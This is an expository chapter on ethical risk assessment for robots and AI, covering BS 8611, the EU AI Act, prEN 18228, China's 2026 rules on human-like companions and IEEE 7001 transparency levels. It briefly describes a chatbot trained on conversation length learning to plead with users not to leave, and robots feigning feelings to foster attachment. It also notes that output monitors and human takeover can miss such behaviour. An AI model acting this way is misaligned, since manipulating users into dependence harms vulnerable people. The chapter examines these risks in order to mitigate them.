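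The most useful result came from comparing the rules with a reference model that domain experts had helped to build. The comparison showed that the robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the experts had included, and that a rule was missing. After adding both, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical checks, each with a pass mark of 0.70. For a severely ill patient in a bad mental state, the rules gave "high risk" a truth value of 0.72, which passed. For a moderately ill patient in good spirits, they gave "try again later" 0.64, which failed. The method's formula also multiplies by the certainty of the final rule, which would lower the result to about 0.51.

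The researchers deserve credit for publishing a failure, and they had so far programmed only the part that rates the risk. The larger problem is that this part estimates the risk of physical harm to the patient, while the dilemma is about both her health and her right to refuse. Under these rules, a seriously ill woman in an average state of mind gets asked again immediately. No input represents the harm of pestering her, so blurring the edges of the scales does not account for it.

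Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a disaster by tracing the sequences of events that could lead to it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply this method to general-purpose AI, focusing mainly on catastrophic harm to society. They explain that an engineer can calculate the risk for a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

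Their assessors therefore start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and trace causal chains from there to effects on society. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each chain in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. To assess the risk that a system gains unauthorised access to sensitive data, for instance, they would use theoretical analysis to identify possible routes of attack and then run tests to find out which ones work.

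If each band on the probability and severity scales spans a factor of ten, an assessor can number the bands upwards and add the two numbers for each hazard. A hazard whose total is at least two higher than another's must have the larger product of probability and severity, wherever in the bands the true values lie. If the totals differ by only one, the order may be wrong. The assessor would then know which comparisons to trust, as long as one unit can measure every harm and the true values lie within the chosen bands.

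The main benefit of Wisakanto and colleagues' approach is that a critic can look up the assumption behind an estimate and challenge it, which is impossible with a bare rating of "medium". The estimates are still expert guesses where no data exist, and a report card can make them look firmer than they are.

### When a risk counts as acceptable

BS 8611 has two tests for whether a risk is acceptable. The risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and a robot should be no riskier than a human doing the same task.

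In British safety law, "reasonably practicable" means that a firm must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If encrypting a home robot's recordings costs £2 a unit, the firm should do it. It could reasonably refuse to pay a psychologist to monitor every conversation. The test is harder to apply to cases in between, such as a shorter daily time limit, because the firm knows what the limit would cost in lost subscriptions but has no comparable figure for the loneliness it might prevent.

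The comparison with a human works well for some tasks. For example, a robot that lifts patients should not drop them more often than nurses do. For other tasks it sets a poor standard. Human recruiters discriminate, so a hiring program that discriminated equally would pass, although the other test would still require its maker to do better where it reasonably could. Comparing error rates also ignores scale. A prejudiced recruiter may reject thirty people in a week, while a program with the same error rate may reject thirty thousand, all for the same reason and with nowhere else to apply. Some hazards also have no human counterpart, such as a robot deceiving a patient into believing it is alive.

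Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act as a whole will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

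The passive wording leaves out the most important point, which is who judges the risk. In practice, the provider does so first. The article sets no acceptable level of risk and gives no formula. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, a phrase that, unlike "reasonably practicable", does not mention cost. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

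Another paragraph limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. If the objection to a welfare-fraud program is that a city should not be scoring its poorest residents at all, no redesign will resolve it, and the provider can argue that someone else is responsible for addressing it.

### prEN 18228, step by step

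prEN 18228 is meant to turn Article 9 into a procedure. The clauses of CEN's draft follow the order below, starting with the objective acceptance criteria that each provider must set for itself. The example, a program that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating, is an illustration.

1. **Prepare.** Management adopts a policy for setting acceptance criteria, and the provider sets them, both for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. It also needs competent staff, a plan and a file for the records. The exam company might decide that the program may wrongly flag no more than one honest student in 1,000, and that no ethnic group's rate may exceed another's by more than a fifth.
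2. **Describe the system.** The provider sets out the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, and any characteristics that affect risk. The intended purpose includes what the advertising promises, so a sales brochure can widen it. A university that treats a flag as proof of guilt would be misusing the program.
3. **Trace the hazards.** Assessors connect each hazard to a scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. The program may track dark-skinned faces badly in dim light. A student then takes an exam at night, the program flags her for looking away, and she loses her marks.
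4. **Estimate and evaluate.** They estimate the probability and severity of each harm and compare the risk with the criteria.
5. **Test.** They write a test plan, monitor the tests and report the results. Some tests may take place in real conditions, with real students who may have to give informed consent.
6. **Control.** They choose measures according to a fixed order of preference, verify that the measures work, evaluate what risk remains, and check that they have covered everything.
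7. **Judge the whole.** They evaluate the overall residual risk. Several risks that are each acceptable may all fall on the same student, for instance one who is dark-skinned, has a tic and shares a noisy flat.
8. **Review and monitor.** They review the process, then continue to collect information after the product is on sale and act on it. Complaints from wrongly accused students would belong here.

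A company that sets its limit before seeing the results cannot quietly pick whatever limit its product happens to meet. This protection is partial, because the draft also provides for updating the criteria. An auditor should be suspicious of an update made just after a bad test.

"Objective" here means only that anyone can check whether a criterion is met, so an objective criterion can still be a terrible one. Anyone can check whether the program wrongly flags fewer than one student in 1,000, but they could check a limit of one in 20 just as easily. The draft has an annex on objective evidence for the criteria, and it describes consulting affected people as useful when a provider defines the criteria. For groups that cannot easily speak for themselves, it recognises "proxies" such as campaign groups, legal representatives and ombudspersons.

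The scope has also narrowed. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a standard covering risks that could affect organisations, markets and "society at large". The scope of the May draft mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights. A harm to society, such as a general loss of trust in exams, now counts only if it affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

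### The 2026 enquiry

At the *enquiry* stage, national standards bodies comment and vote on a European draft. The enquiry for prEN 18228 opened on 7 May 2026, nearly 15 months after its due date. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments until 9 July, while Germany's comment period ran until November. CEN's catalogue entry still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with no result.

A draft standard can fail its enquiry vote. In January, prEN 18286, the draft quality management standard for the AI Act, fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the share of population they represented. It drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The failure caused only a short delay. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the standard as published and prEN 18228 as still under development.

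CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional and temporary measure for AI standards. After a positive enquiry, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18228, a well-founded objection to how the draft treats rights could wait years while companies rely on the first edition.

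The draft urgently needs at least one correction. The only other standard its users must consult is prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité listed that document as three parts, with part 1 covering only logging.

### Whether anyone may trade rights against benefits

Product risk management accepts some harm in return for a product's benefits, as society accepts some road deaths in return for transport. Some people think this reasoning should not apply to rights. A right is meant to protect a person when others would gain from overriding it, so a company can't justify infringing someone's right by saying that the benefits outweigh the harm. The person harmed is also often not the one who benefits. For example, if a university replaces exam invigilators with software that wrongly accuses a student of cheating, the university saves money while the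 student may lose her degree.

This objection is stronger because the draft defines acceptable risk as a level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". Rights exist partly to protect minorities from those values. If most people don't mind software that watches one unpopular group, their indifference should not make the risk acceptable.

European law already allows some weighing of rights against other aims. CEN's draft distinguishes *absolute rights*, such as freedom from torture, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from *qualified rights*, such as privacy, which can lawfully be limited under certain conditions. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limitation must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to protecting other people's rights.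 This test is much stricter than a cost-benefit calculation, and a company's profit does not count as a permitted aim.

A rule that no probability of interference is acceptable would also be impractical. Every hiring program and every human recruiter has some chance of discriminating, so the rule would forbid both.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating planned and accidental interference with fundamental rights as the same thing. The exam program *will* film students in their bedrooms, because that is how it works. The probability is 1, so a risk formula adds nothing, and the question is whether the filming is lawful and proportionate. If it isn't, a low severity score doesn't make it acceptable. For planned interference like this, a provider needs a legal analysis first, and it would be a mistake for a standard to let a risk score replace it. The program *may* also wrongly flag a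 student because of her skin colour. This is accidental but can't be ruled out, so it makes sense to estimate the probability, reduce it and set a limit. Acceptance criteria are a reasonable tool for this kind of interference. The draft's annex on fundamental rights includes a part on setting criteria for interferences, and the final text ought to distinguish clearly between the two kinds.

### Whether private standards bodies should decide

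CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and a standard on acceptable interference with rights involves political as well as technical choices. The European Commission names Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, as the complainant in a case brought to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group complained that the two bodies need not publish the names of the people who draft the standards or the minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balanced mix of interests.

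Defenders of the system have several answers. CEN-CENELEC says that the enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders, which ensures "full transparency and inclusiveness". Trade unions take part in the effort to widen participation, and ETUC provides the secretariat for that effort's newsletter. The Commission received prEN 18228 before the enquiry and will decide whether to cite the finished standard. A provider that dislikes the standard can show compliance in another way.

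These answers are only partly convincing. According to the same newsletter, all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The German edition of CEN's draft costs at least €173.40, which is little for a software company but a lot for a student who wants to know what the exam program may do to her. Only providers, and not the people whose rights are at stake, can choose to ignore the standard.

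In a letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for a meeting on whether it has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and on how it would handle requests for documents (Anjinho, 2026). She cited a March 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. That case concerned finished standards, so it does not settle who may read drafts and minutes.

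On 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, meaning that the Commission had not broken the rules of good administration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for improvements, evidently because she thought the process could be more open.

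prEN 18228 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable in its own product, at least until an authority or a court disagrees, and greater openness would not change that. If the committee set the levels instead, critics could accuse it of making law in private. A middle course would be for legislators or regulators to set levels for the most serious uses, such as the rate at which an exam program may wrongly flag students, and for the standards bodies to specify how to measure them.

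## How ethical risks are reduced by design

A team must address any risk it finds unacceptable, and machine safety has an established order for doing so. ISO 12100, the machinery standard that BS 8611 builds on, sets out three steps. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, then adds guards and other protective devices for whatever risk remains. Finally, the manufacturer uses warnings, instructions and training to tell users about any risk that is still left. The manufacturer may not use a warning label instead of a guard just because the label is cheaper.

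An office paper shredder has all three: a slot too narrow for a finger, a switch that cuts the power when someone lifts the lid, and a label with a warning to keep children away. The slot and the switch protect even people who are tired, drunk or unable to read, although the switch no longer does so if it jams or somebody tapes it down. The label protects only people who notice it, understand it and act on it. If four in five people notice it, four in five of those understand it, and four in five of those act on it, the label works for about half of people (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

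Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to reduce risks by design. The other two steps are to control the risks they cannot eliminate, and to give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training.

### Inherently ethical design

BS 8611 extends the order of risk-reduction measures to ethical hazards. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, the first edition calls for "inherently ethical design" and, where that is not practicable, safeguards and protective measures. A later clause covers information for use in the form of markings on the robot, the user manual and the service manual.

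The word "inherently" fits ethical risks only loosely. A shredder's narrow slot keeps fingers out whatever the owner does, but no script can guarantee that a lonely man won't build his day around a robot. In practice the first step means removing the feature that causes the harm, as the assessors of RoboTed did with its child minder. This can hurt the manufacturer more than it would with an ordinary machine. A safer slot loses few sales because it takes away nothing that shredder buyers want. But a companion robot's displays of affection may be the main reason people buy it, which gives its manufacturer a strong motive to keep them and add a warning instead.

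The guide's clause on verification describes an "ethical verification system" that runs independently of the robot's main controls and monitors its actions. This system could also serve as a protective measure. If a robot's chatbot composed the sentence "I cried when you left", the system could block it before the robot spoke. It can fail, however, when the chatbot produces a phrase the system's designers did not anticipate.

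The drafters also accept that some users cannot read the instruction book, notice a warning sign or understand an alarm, and they want designers to make sure that this creates no additional risk. Warnings can fail at every stage for children and confused adults. A four-year-old cannot read a label, and a person with dementia may understand that the robot is a machine one day and forget it the next. If the chance of success at each of three stages falls from four in five to two in five, the warning works for about 6 per cent of people instead of half. Manufacturers can address the warning to a parent or nurse, but that helps only while that person is there to act on it.

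### Attachment, discrimination and filming

The table applies the order to three invented cases.

| Hazard | Change the design | Add a safeguard | Inform people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot invites a resident's attachment | No claims to have feelings; no pleas to stay | Alert staff if he skips meals or visits to be with it | Tell him it is a machine; teach staff the signs of dependence |
| A hiring model ranks women lower | Stop training it on managers' past choices | Compare shortlisting rates; reread a sample of rejected applications | Tell the employer where the model is unreliable; tell applicants that a program scored them |
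| A delivery robot films bystanders | Use distance sensors where they suffice; discard images once the robot has steered by them | Blur faces before storage; restrict who can watch | Put a sign on the robot |

Suppose a care robot brings drinks to a man with early dementia and chats with him. Even if its designers delete "I missed you" from the script, he may grow attached to it because it visits every morning, uses his name and always speaks patiently. The safeguards therefore have to cover the robot's removal. If the care home plans to end the robot's contract, a member of staff could start joining the morning visits some weeks beforehand and continue them afterwards.

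Deleting the applicant's sex from the hiring model's data often achieves little, because career breaks, part-time work and the name of a women's college carry much of the same information. A more fundamental change is to alter what the model predicts. A model that predicts whom the managers would have hired will learn their prejudices. Predicting who does the job well may avoid this, provided the appraisals the model learns from are fair. The company could also stop ranking applicants and offer every qualified applicant the same work test.

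A human check is a common safeguard, but companies can easily put it in the wrong place. Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women apply, and the model shortlists 100 men and 60 women. A recruiter who reviews only the shortlist will find 160 decent candidates and no reason to object to any of them. The 40 other women who would have been shortlisted at the men's rate are among the rejected applicants, whose applications nobody reads. To find them, the recruiter has to read some of the rejected applications, preferably without seeing the model's scores. Telling the employer about the model's weakness is still worthwhile, but the people harmed are the applicants who lose the chance of a job.

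A delivery robot has to detect pedestrians but does not necessarily have to recognise them, and laser or ultrasonic sensors are often enough for that. If it also needs a camera to read traffic lights, it can process the images on board and then discard them. This prevents many later leaks, whereas encrypting stored images would only make those leaks harder.

A sign on a robot does little for passers-by, because the robot may have filmed them before they are close enough to read it. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, observe that robots' sensors often record passers-by without their noticing. They add that China's personal information law provides a basic framework but no workable guidance for devices that are always present and sensing.

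### China's limits on human-like AI and robots

Under BS 8611 and the European draft standard, manufacturers largely choose their own mitigations, whereas Chinese authorities have begun to specify some. Three texts from 2026 contain similar limits but differ greatly in how binding they are.

| Text | Date | Subject | Force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | Issued 10 April; in effect since 15 July | AI services for continuing emotional interaction | Binding |
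| Ethics guideline for intelligent robots | 30 November | Robot research and development | Advisory |
| National standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots | Proposed 2 December | Humanoid robots, from development to recycling | Planned; would be mandatory |

Five Chinese government departments issued the interim measures for services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and way of talking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The measures don't cover customer-service bots, work assistants or teaching programs that involve no such relationship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that services used only for research and development are probably exempt too, because the rules cover what companies offer to the public.

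Several of the duties are specific enough for an inspector to check with a phone and a clock:

- The provider must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not use further conversation to hold the user back.
- No provider may offer a minor a virtual relative or a virtual partner. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services.

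Latham & Watkins lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. In the law firm City-Yuwa's (2026) Japanese translation of the article, the reminder applies to every user, and people who seem dependent must also get a conspicuous notice that they are talking to an AI. This matters to providers because a timer can trigger the reminder, but the notice requires a person or program to judge the user's state of mind.

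The measures also prohibit providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers also may not flatter users excessively in ways that create dependence and damage their real relationships.

The fines are small. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. For a service with a million registered users, the maximum is a fifth of a yuan per user. The authorities can also order the service to stop, which is a much greater threat to a company.

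The limits changed between the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 and the text that became law. The draft would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives, but the final text does not. The limits for minors became stricter. The draft allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent, while the final text forbids virtual relatives and partners even with consent. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user announced a suicide attempt. The final text requires providers to offer help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, but no longer specifies that a human must take over. The two-hour reminder is also milder than the draft version, which told users to pause.

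China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines for intelligent robots, which an ethics subcommittee had drafted. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry a prominent sign that they are robots and must not imitate human identity in ways that mislead people. People must be able to intervene, take control, and suspend or end what the robot is doing.

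Developers of robots that offer emotional interaction or long-term company should assess how attached or dependent users become and how hard they find it to leave. They should also build in a way to end both the interaction and the relationship. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, developers must not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment.

The guideline is sternly worded, but the newspaper *People's Daily* describes it as a reference for research institutions and researchers. A developer does not break the law just by ignoring it, although some of the same conduct may violate the interim measures once the product reaches the public.

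In these texts, the rule on optimisation comes closest to inherently ethical design for a robot that learns. If engineers reward a chatbot for long conversations, it may learn to plead with people when they say goodbye, even though nobody programmed it to. Removing the reward removes that cause, whereas a filter has to catch each plea. The rule is narrow, however. A company could reward subscription renewals instead, and if users who are attached to the chatbot renew more often, it may learn the same behaviour. An inspector would need to check what the chosen target correlates with as well as what the company calls it.

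The visible sign is much weaker. Duan and colleagues argue that people are significantly less likely to become dependent once they know they are dealing with a machine, but they offer no evidence, and children hug Purrble even though they can usually see that it is a toy. A sign can, however, prevent deception about what the robot is. Gao Xuesong, a researcher whom Liu Yin quotes in *Science and Technology Daily*, makes the more modest argument that people can decide how to deal with a robot only if they know it is one.

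Human takeover also requires an operator who can tell when to use the stop button. Li Tao of Nankai University, another of Liu's experts, says that oversight must be a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. An operator watching 60 delivery robots at once has the authority to stop any of them, but very little chance of noticing which one needs it.

Developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting, and seek another ethics review if necessary. Moving a hotel robot to a dementia ward, for example, clearly calls for a new assessment. The rule is harder to apply to a robot that learns a little every day, because no single day's change is major. Its developer could fix a set of test conversations at launch, repeat them monthly, and reassess the robot once its answers differ from the original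 ones by more than a stated amount.

China already had a framework for humanoid robot standards that included safety and ethics, as TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) reported in February. On 2 December, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory standard on ethical design, along with eight other mandatory standards on matters such as electrical and mechanical safety. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December, but only on the plan to write the ethics standard.

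Under the standard the ministry intends to draft, as reported by Xinhua, a humanoid robot would indicate that it is a robot whenever it is switched on. It would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact and have a single control for turning off its emotional mode. It would protect privacy automatically in private settings, clear data within a time limit, and have its data irreversibly destroyed when the owner scraps it. The standard would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship, but the drafters have yet to say how much is excessive. Any of these provisions could change before a standard is issued.

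### Fixed limits and individual assessment

A fixed limit works even without an agreed measure of dependence, because an inspector only has to check whether a reminder appears after two hours. The limit also applies to competitors, so a company that lets users leave freely does not lose them to one that urges them to stay.

Fixed time limits fit individual cases poorly. A bedridden man may benefit from talking to a robot for three hours, while a woman who talks to hers for 20 minutes a day may have stopped answering her daughter's calls. Heavy use can also stay under a fixed limit. Someone who uses a service for six 110-minute sessions in a day spends 11 hours on it but may never see the two-hour reminder, unless regulators count sessions separated by short breaks as continuous use.

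Age is another fixed limit. In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University object that the interim measures divide users into minors, adults and the elderly, and give special protection only to minors and the elderly. A 35-year-old with a severe mental illness falls under the ordinary rules. Under China's Civil Code, they point out, a person's legal capacity depends on mental condition as well as age.

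One proposal borrows from finance, where a firm must check that a risky investment suits the customer. Before a user turned on an intense feature such as a customised romantic partner, the provider would assess them through questionnaires, their behaviour and any medical reports they chose to supply. It would then match the features to the risk and repeat the assessment when the user's behaviour changed. Users could challenge the result and have a person review it.

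This would fit individuals much better than an age band, but it would also give companion companies a file on each customer's mental health. Dong and Wang recognise the danger and would forbid using the results for commercial profiling or price discrimination. But the company would still hold the data, and anyone who stole it could ignore those restrictions. A lonely person might also lie on the questionnaire to keep the feature.

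The plan would require a provider to get a nominated contact's consent before offering emotional companionship to someone with a mental illness or intellectual disability, even though the contact is not supposed to control access to the service. These requirements conflict if the contact refuses. An adult with depression may also reasonably object to needing his brother's permission to talk to a chatbot.

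Fixed limits seem best where they disadvantage hardly anyone. Few users benefit from a robot that makes it hard for them to leave, for example, so a flat ban would do little harm. Individual assessment is worth the effort where the same feature helps one person and harms another. A simulated daughter might calm one woman with dementia and help a swindler empty another's bank account. The dropped ban would have protected the second woman but denied the first that comfort. Under the final rules, both cases depend on the provider's judgement and the general prohibition on manipulation.

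### When mitigations conflict

A mitigation can create a new risk or undo another mitigation. BS 8611 raises the possibility of several ethical verification systems running side by side, such as one for privacy and one for environmental effects. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* notes that conflicts between them "have to be managed somehow". In a care home, for example, a privacy monitor might switch off a robot's camera at the bathroom door when the safety monitor needs it to detect whether the resident has fallen.

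Returning to the first step sometimes removes such a conflict. A coarse depth sensor can show that someone is lying on the floor without producing a recognisable picture of her, so neither monitor has to override the other. A team that only adds safeguards to the existing camera will keep having to choose between detecting falls and protecting privacy.

**Logging and privacy.** Investigators need more records after an accident when more companies help to build and run the robot. Chen, Yuan and Li (2026), in another Han Kun commentary, write that the maker of a robot's body, the supplier of its AI model, the cloud company and the customer may each know only part of what happened. Unless their software versions, permissions and logs match up, a contract that divides responsibility between them will not be enough to establish the facts. However, a complete log from a home robot also creates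 a privacy risk because it records family life.

The interim measures contain this conflict, since they require providers to keep network logs as the law requires and to let users delete their chat histories. A provider can largely meet both requirements by keeping two records. One would hold the time, software version, command and motor movements, which would often explain a collision. The other would hold sound and pictures and, like RoboTed's logger, keep only the last few hours, unless an accident locked them. To detect slower psychological harm, a provider could log daily minutes of use, which would show growing dependence without recording conversations but would also expose private habits, such as being awake at four every morning.

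Human takeover has a similar drawback, because an operator who frees a delivery robot from a kerb needs to see the street, including the people on it. The company can restrict the video link to times when the robot signals that it needs help, but the operator cannot control the robot without some view of bystanders.

**Detecting distress.** The interim measures require providers to respond when a user is in extreme danger, while protecting the user's privacy. To detect the danger, a program has to examine intimate conversations, and it will make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million users and 100 of them are in danger on a given day. A program that detects 90 per cent of those users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If the provider phones an emergency contact after every alarm, more than nine in ten calls will disclose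 the private conversation of a user who was not in danger. A trained person could check the alarms first and prevent most of the mistaken calls, but a stranger would then read the users' messages.

The right to leave complicates this further. If a user writes that he wants to die and then presses the exit button, the provider must stop the service promptly, without using further conversation to keep him there, but it must also intervene. It can meet both duties by ending the chat and notifying his emergency contact, which is a good reason to obtain a working phone number beforehand.

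**Warmth and benefit.** The hardest conflict arises when the same feature makes a robot both hazardous and useful. If a friendly robot persuades residents with dementia to drink enough water, a colder one may reduce attachment but leave more of them dehydrated. China's interim measures do not forbid warmth, and they encourage companionship services for older people. Duan and colleagues read the measures as directed at manipulation, not at emotional expression or human-like appearance.

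A designer can start by separating the kinds of warmth a robot shows. Patience, a gentle voice and using a resident's name may help him to drink. Claiming to be lonely without him probably adds little to that, and it gives him a reason to worry about the robot. A care home could compare versions of the robot with and without the claims of loneliness, measuring how much residents drink and how distressed they are when the robot goes away for repair. If residents drank as much without the claims, the home would have no reason to keep them. If they drank much less, the assessors would have to count that as a harm too and weigh it against the harm of attachment.

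Other mitigations can also hurt this resident. A spoken reminder that the robot is a machine could upset him each time he has forgotten, so a permanent light or badge would be kinder, even if he understands it less well. A single off switch for the emotional mode would let a tired nurse instantly take away what the resident believes is a friend. The home should decide in advance who may use the switch, and the designer could make the mode turn off gradually unless someone is in danger.

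## How ethical requirements are tested

When a designer stops a care robot from claiming to be lonely, a tester can verify the change by searching the robot's conversations for such claims. Validating the change is harder, because the care home has to find out whether residents are better off.

*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* states that the results of validation are expected to vary between users. More fundamentally, it explains that checking a robot for its intended use requires a precise ethical specification, which may be hard to obtain.

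The requirement that a robot must not deceive residents is too vague to test. A testable version might be that, in 1,000 conversations, the robot never claims to have feelings and always answers truthfully when a resident asks whether it is alive. But a robot could pass this test and still convince a resident that it loves him by lowering its head whenever he leaves. Making a requirement precise enough to test tends to leave out part of the original concern. The team also needs to decide before testing what counts as a pass, such as whether it is enough for 18 of 20 residents to understand that the robot is a machine.

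### The six methods in BS 8611

Winfield and Winkle count 20 ethical hazards in the 2016 edition, which also suggests how to check the mitigations and lists six methods for doing so. The table applies these methods to a companion robot in a care home. Its pass marks are illustrative, because the guide sets none of this kind.

| Method | What the team does | Hazards it suits | A possible pass |
|---|---|---|---|
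| User validation | Watches and questions intended users as they use the robot | Deception, attachment, over-trust, fear | After a month, no resident skips meals or visits to be with the robot |
| Software verification | Checks the program, or a model of it, against written rules | Loss of human control, forbidden actions | In every state of the model, the stop command halts the motors |
| Expert guidance | Has psychologists, nurses or ethicists examine the design and the test results | Loss of dignity and other hazards with no agreed measure | Two specialists, working separately, find no serious hazard that the team has missed |
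| Economic and social assessment | Studies jobs, costs and relations between people | Loss of employment, less human contact | Staff spend as much time with residents a year later as before |
| Legal assessment | Has lawyers compare the design and its use with the law | Loss of privacy, discrimination | Every recording has a lawful basis, including those of visitors |
| Compliance tests | Follows the set procedure in a standard or regulation | Hazards that another standard covers, such as weak security | The robot passes every test in the chosen security standard |

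Compliance tests should be more repeatable than the judgments of ethicists, who may well disagree with one another. But a team that used only repeatable methods would learn little about whether users become attached to a system. The guide suggests user validation and expert guidance for testing deception and needless human likeness.

User validation can also contradict the advice in BS 8611. In *Assessing and addressing ethical risk from anthropomorphism and deception*, Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021) concluded from two studies of a socially assistive robot that human likeness was important to the robot's function and carried a relatively low ethical risk. BS 8611 suggests avoiding human likeness, but they would let each user have more or less of it.

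The guide borrows other techniques from the makers of aircraft, cars and machine tools, such as independent safety systems that limit the effects of a failure. It also warns that autonomous systems are prone to unexpected behaviour, so testers need to consider why a system made a decision as well as what it did. For example, a hiring program might reject an unsuitable applicant because of her postcode. The result would look correct, so a test of results alone would miss the fault until a suitable applicant with the same postcode applied.

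### IEEE 7001: transparency in numbered levels

IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, gives testers something definite to check when they ask why a system acted as it did. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by people who helped to write the standard, describes the draft. The draft defines transparency as honest information, relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that the recipient can understand.

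Since a repair engineer and a frightened patient need different information, the standard has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, for no transparency, and can run up to 5. The tester decides only whether the feature required for a level is present. These are the draft's levels for robots, in shortened form, for two of the groups:

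| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
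| 4 | A function that answers "What would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a log at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. Designers may meet the levels for users separately, for example by offering the simulation without the manual.

Winfield and colleagues apply the scales to RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear, with its data logger added. The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual that covers addiction, deception and over-trust, and the family gets an interactive guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it powers up or wakes. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has a safety certificate for electric toys, with documents on how the maker validated the system. It also reaches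 level 2 for investigators because it has the logger, and level 2 for lawyers because it has an ethical risk assessment.

Each of these is easy to check but leaves something out. A child may hear the announcement every morning and still believe that the bear loves her. The lawyers' level requires an assessment but doesn't require it to be done well. If the bear told a child where to find matches, a level 2 log could help to establish what happened, but explaining why the remote chatbot chose that answer would take level 4. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the same gap in driverless cars, whose simple recorders showed what went wrong but not why.

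A system complies with the draft IEEE 7001 standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a decent manual would qualify. This falls far short of the standard's general principle that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. Winfield and colleagues accept that a claim of compliance alone would mislead, and want makers to state the level reached for every group. The level needed for each group depends on an ethical risk assessment.

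In the second example, the maker of an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner chooses level 3 for investigators and records that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording the reason is useful because, if a later update lets the machine learn, anyone reading the file can see that the reason no longer holds.

In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now produce a fluent answer to either question, but the answer meets the definition only if it is honest about the causes. To check this, a tester would have to compare the robot's explanations with its log, or change the cause it gave and see whether its behaviour changes.

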